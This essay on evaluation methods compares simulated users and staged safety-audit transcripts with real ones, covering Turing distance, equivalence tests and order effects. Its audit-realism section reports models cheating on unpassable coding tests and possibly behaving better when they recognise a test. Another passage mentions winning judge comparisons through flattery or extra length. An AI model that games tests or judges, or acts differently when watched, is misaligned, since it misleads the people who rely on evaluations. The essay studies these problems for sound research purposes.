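An average of 50% can also hide large errors in opposite directions. Suppose judges mistake the simulator for the real user in 90% of conversations about mathematics and 10% of conversations about writing, with equal numbers of each. The average is 50%, a perfect score. But anyone who knew this pattern could identify the simulator 90% of the time by accepting the judges' verdicts on writing and reversing those on mathematics.

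Calculating the distance for each kind of conversation and then averaging the distances avoids this problem, and gives 40 points here. Chen and colleagues do something similar with customers' decisions. They sorted 3,866 real sessions into 762 groups of similar customers and measured the gap in each group between the simulated and real shares of customers who gave their contact details. A simulator does badly on this measure if the right share of its customers give contact details overall but they are in the wrong groups. General models often got even the overall share wrong. Between 5.8% and 79.7% of their simulated customers gave contact details, compared with 51.2% of real ones.

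If evaluators split the results down to single conversations, with ten judgements each, even a perfect simulator would show an average distance of about 12 points from a tie through luck alone. Judges may also consistently prefer one of two real people's messages because it seems more typical, so a clear preference in a single pair doesn't prove that either message came from a machine. Evaluators would need to know how strongly judges favour one side when the two conversations come from different real users. A human–human control that compares a conversation with itself doesn't measure this.

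Errors can also cancel out between judges. When Hathidara and colleagues evaluated GPT-4o's simulations of Chatbot Arena users, GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges clearly favoured the simulated users, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave results near or below zero. An average over judges that disagree this much can look like a tie.

### Showing that two things are equivalent

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 recorded sessions with coding agents into tasks for new agents. Its simulated user works from an analysis of what the original user wanted and when that person stepped in, and comments only when the new agent's work calls for it. In 312 judgements, the simulated user passed for the real one 46% of the time (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%).

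That interval includes 50%, so the result is not significantly different from a tie, but it extends to 41%, so it doesn't establish a tie. Treating "no significant difference" as success would reward small studies. For example, if a simulator passes for the real user in 14 of 20 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 86%, which includes 50% only because the study was so small.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the two are alike. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the largest departure from 50% that would not matter for their purpose. They then run two one-sided tests to rule out a true rate more than the margin below 50% or more than the margin above it. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin of 50%.

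For the simulated coding-agent user, the 90% interval is about 41% to 51%, which fits within a ten-point margin (40% to 60%) but not a five-point one (45% to 55%). Even a perfect simulator would need about 860 independent judgements for an 80% chance of passing with the five-point margin.

Passing with a margin chosen after seeing the data proves little, because some margin will always be wide enough. Controls are still needed after a pass, because two thousand coin tosses would almost certainly pass with a margin of five points, and so would a large group of careless judges.

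### Realism win rates and presentation order

The same kind of score can measure whether a safety test looks like real use. Petri is an automated auditor that places AI models in staged situations to see whether they misbehave. Its results are less reliable if a model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) therefore show an LLM judge one transcript of an audit and one of real use. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for real use.

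They first tested audits in which a model had to fix a bug but faced a test that it could not pass honestly. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. A tie would be 50%, so the gap shrank from about 45 points to 17. The audited model cheated about as often as before.

A tie may be the wrong target when the two sets of transcripts cover different situations. Kissane and colleagues also compared real transcripts with each other and found that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to mistake those with harmful requests for tests. A perfectly realistic audit of a harmful request would therefore score below 50% against a mixture of transcripts with ordinary and harmful requests. The fair target is the score that real transcripts with harmful requests get against the same mixture.

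Menon found that the order of the transcripts could change the result. He compared ten audits with ten real conversations, using each order equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the audit as more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the audit came second. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

Using both orders equally removes this shift from the average, but the comparisons decided by order still pull the average toward 50%. Suppose order decides 40% of comparisons and the audit wins 25% of the rest. The balanced win rate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%, which makes the audit look more realistic than it would to a judge who ignored order. Evaluators should report the win rate for each order as well as the average.

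When the judges rated each transcript separately, no audit had a higher average rating than any real conversation, which implied a realism win rate of 0%. In direct comparisons with balanced order, Menon measured higher win rates of 28% to 45% with Sonnet and 4% to 7% with Opus. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet sometimes confidently rated real transcripts as tests, so separate ratings are not a reliable standard either.

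### Looking human and behaving like a user

A low Turing distance is useful only if the simulator also serves its purpose. Dou and colleagues wanted simulated conversations to lead to the same judgment of an assistant's quality as real ones. They had GPT-4o rate the assistants in simulated conversations and compared these ratings with those from real users. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of ratings for two simulators on each task. A correlation of 1 means that the assistants rank in the same order in both sets.

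| Task | Information given to the simulator | Turing distance | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Writing habits and message length | 5.1 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | Interaction habits | 14.5 | 0.77 |
| Documents | Interaction habits and message length | 6.8 | 0.64 |
| Documents | Full profile | 31.8 | 0.70 |

In both tasks, the simulator that was hardest to tell from real users gave a less accurate picture of the assistants than one that was easier to spot. Each correlation is based on only 27 groups of conversations, so the differences could be due to chance. Even so, the results don't support choosing a simulator by Turing distance alone.

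Style ratings can also rank simulators differently from Turing distance. In document writing, the simulator rated highest for interaction style (3.18 out of 5) had a distance of 24 points, while the one given only the user's message length was rated 2.95 and had a distance of 11. Phan and colleagues similarly found that the models with the closest style were not the hardest to tell from humans. They point out that a simulator can match a user's style without matching how the user reveals information over several turns.

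The most useful comparison measures results instead of appearance. The same GPT-5.5 agent attempted a set of customer-service tasks with different users. Its success rate was 63.6% with real users and 82% to 84% with users played by leading general models, which made the tasks too easy. Basic Qwen models made them too hard, lowering the success rate by 15 to 16 points. With simulators trained to play users, the rate was off by at most 10.3 points. This score is also two-sided, because a success rate that is too high with simulated users is as misleading as one that is too low.

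A simulated user also has to react when an agent behaves differently from the one in the recording. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested this in *SWE-WhatIf* by replaying 89 recorded coding sessions with two versions of the same agent, one instructed to repeat actions that the original user had objected to and the other to avoid them. A realistic simulated user should get better results with the second version or need fewer messages, so a tie between the two versions means the simulated user failed the test.

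With Kim and colleagues' own simulator, the second agent won 66% of comparisons. With the simulator from Wu and colleagues, it won 56%, not significantly different from a tie. That simulator often had no suitable message for the new situation and let the agent carry on. A simulated user can evidently come close to passing for a real one and still react too little to what an agent does. But Kim and colleagues designed both the test and the winning simulator, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

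Sixteen programmers also read replies from simulated versions of themselves and marked 49% as "Sounds like me", 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. The 49% is not a tie, because the ideal score on this question is 100%.

### The case against aiming for a tie

The main objection to these scores is that people are often a poor standard. Microsoft's diagnostic system would have to give up more than half of its correct diagnoses to tie with the physicians in the company's study of difficult cases. A programming assistant that aimed for a tie would have to introduce bugs as often as human programmers do.

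The objection is decisive for tasks like these. A tie target also would not prevent judge exploitation. A model whose work deserved to win 35% of comparisons could use flattery or extra length to reach 50%, and a two-sided score would count this as perfect. Developers would lose real improvements and still not know whether the judge was reliable. A win rate above 50% justifies checking the work with experts or an answer key, but not making the work worse.

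The objection fails when the purpose is to represent people as they are, faults included. Phan and colleagues trained their simulator to show 13 awkward habits they had found in real conversations, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned or adding requirements after the work had begun.

Some evidence suggests that copying these faults helps with training. Agents that practised with this simulator averaged 29.5 across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did better with each of the nine simulated users in the final test, but the advantage could shrink with human users.

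A simulator that ties with experienced online workers may be a poor stand-in for elderly patients or impatient customers, so the reference group should be the people the assistant will serve. Evaluators should also check important minorities separately, so that errors in different groups do not cancel out in the overall score.

Kim and colleagues warn that others could use a convincing simulation of a particular person to impersonate that person without consent. So even when a tie with humans is the right technical target for a simulator, achieving it can be a reason to restrict who may use the simulator.

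A tie with humans is a suitable target for simulated users and for test scenarios that must pass for real ones, as long as the real examples used for comparison match the situation. It is a bad target for diagnosis, programming, summaries and factual questions, where a better output is more useful even if few people could have produced it. Some tasks need both kinds of score. A continuation of a novel, for example, should match the author's style, but its plot can be better than the author's. Evaluators can ask one group of judges which passage the author wrote and another group which passage is better, aiming for a tie on the first question and setting no upper limit on the second.
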